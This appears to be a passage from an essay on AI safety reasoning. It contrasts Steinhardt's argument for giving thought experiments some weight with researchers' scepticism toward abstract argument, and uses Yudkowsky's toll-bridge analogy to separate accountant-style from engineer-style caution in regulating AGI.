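Steinhardt argues for giving thought experiments some weight, on grounds an engineer could accept. Machine-learning systems have repeatedly gained new kinds of ability as developers made them larger, so experience suggests that future systems will differ in kind from present ones. They may fail in ways no current system does, and some of these failures may appear too quickly for people to wait and see. He is equally critical of philosophers who ignore data, because he thinks people can learn a surprising amount about later systems from well-chosen experiments on today's.

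Many researchers are more sceptical of abstract argument than Steinhardt is. They don't think a chain of plausible steps can establish a dramatic conclusion without data, and they have some reason for this, since plenty of clever arguments about the future have turned out wrong. This attitude is sensible for deciding what to believe, but it doesn't settle what to do while the data are missing. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001 that being conservative means different things in the two cases. If planners expect 10,000 vehicles a day on a new toll bridge, a cautious accountant budgets for tolls from only 5,000, while a cautious engineer designs the bridge to hold ten times the expected traffic, with every vehicle a heavy truck. A researcher who says it is too early to predict catastrophe is cautious like the accountant, but a government deciding how to regulate AGI also needs the engineer's caution.
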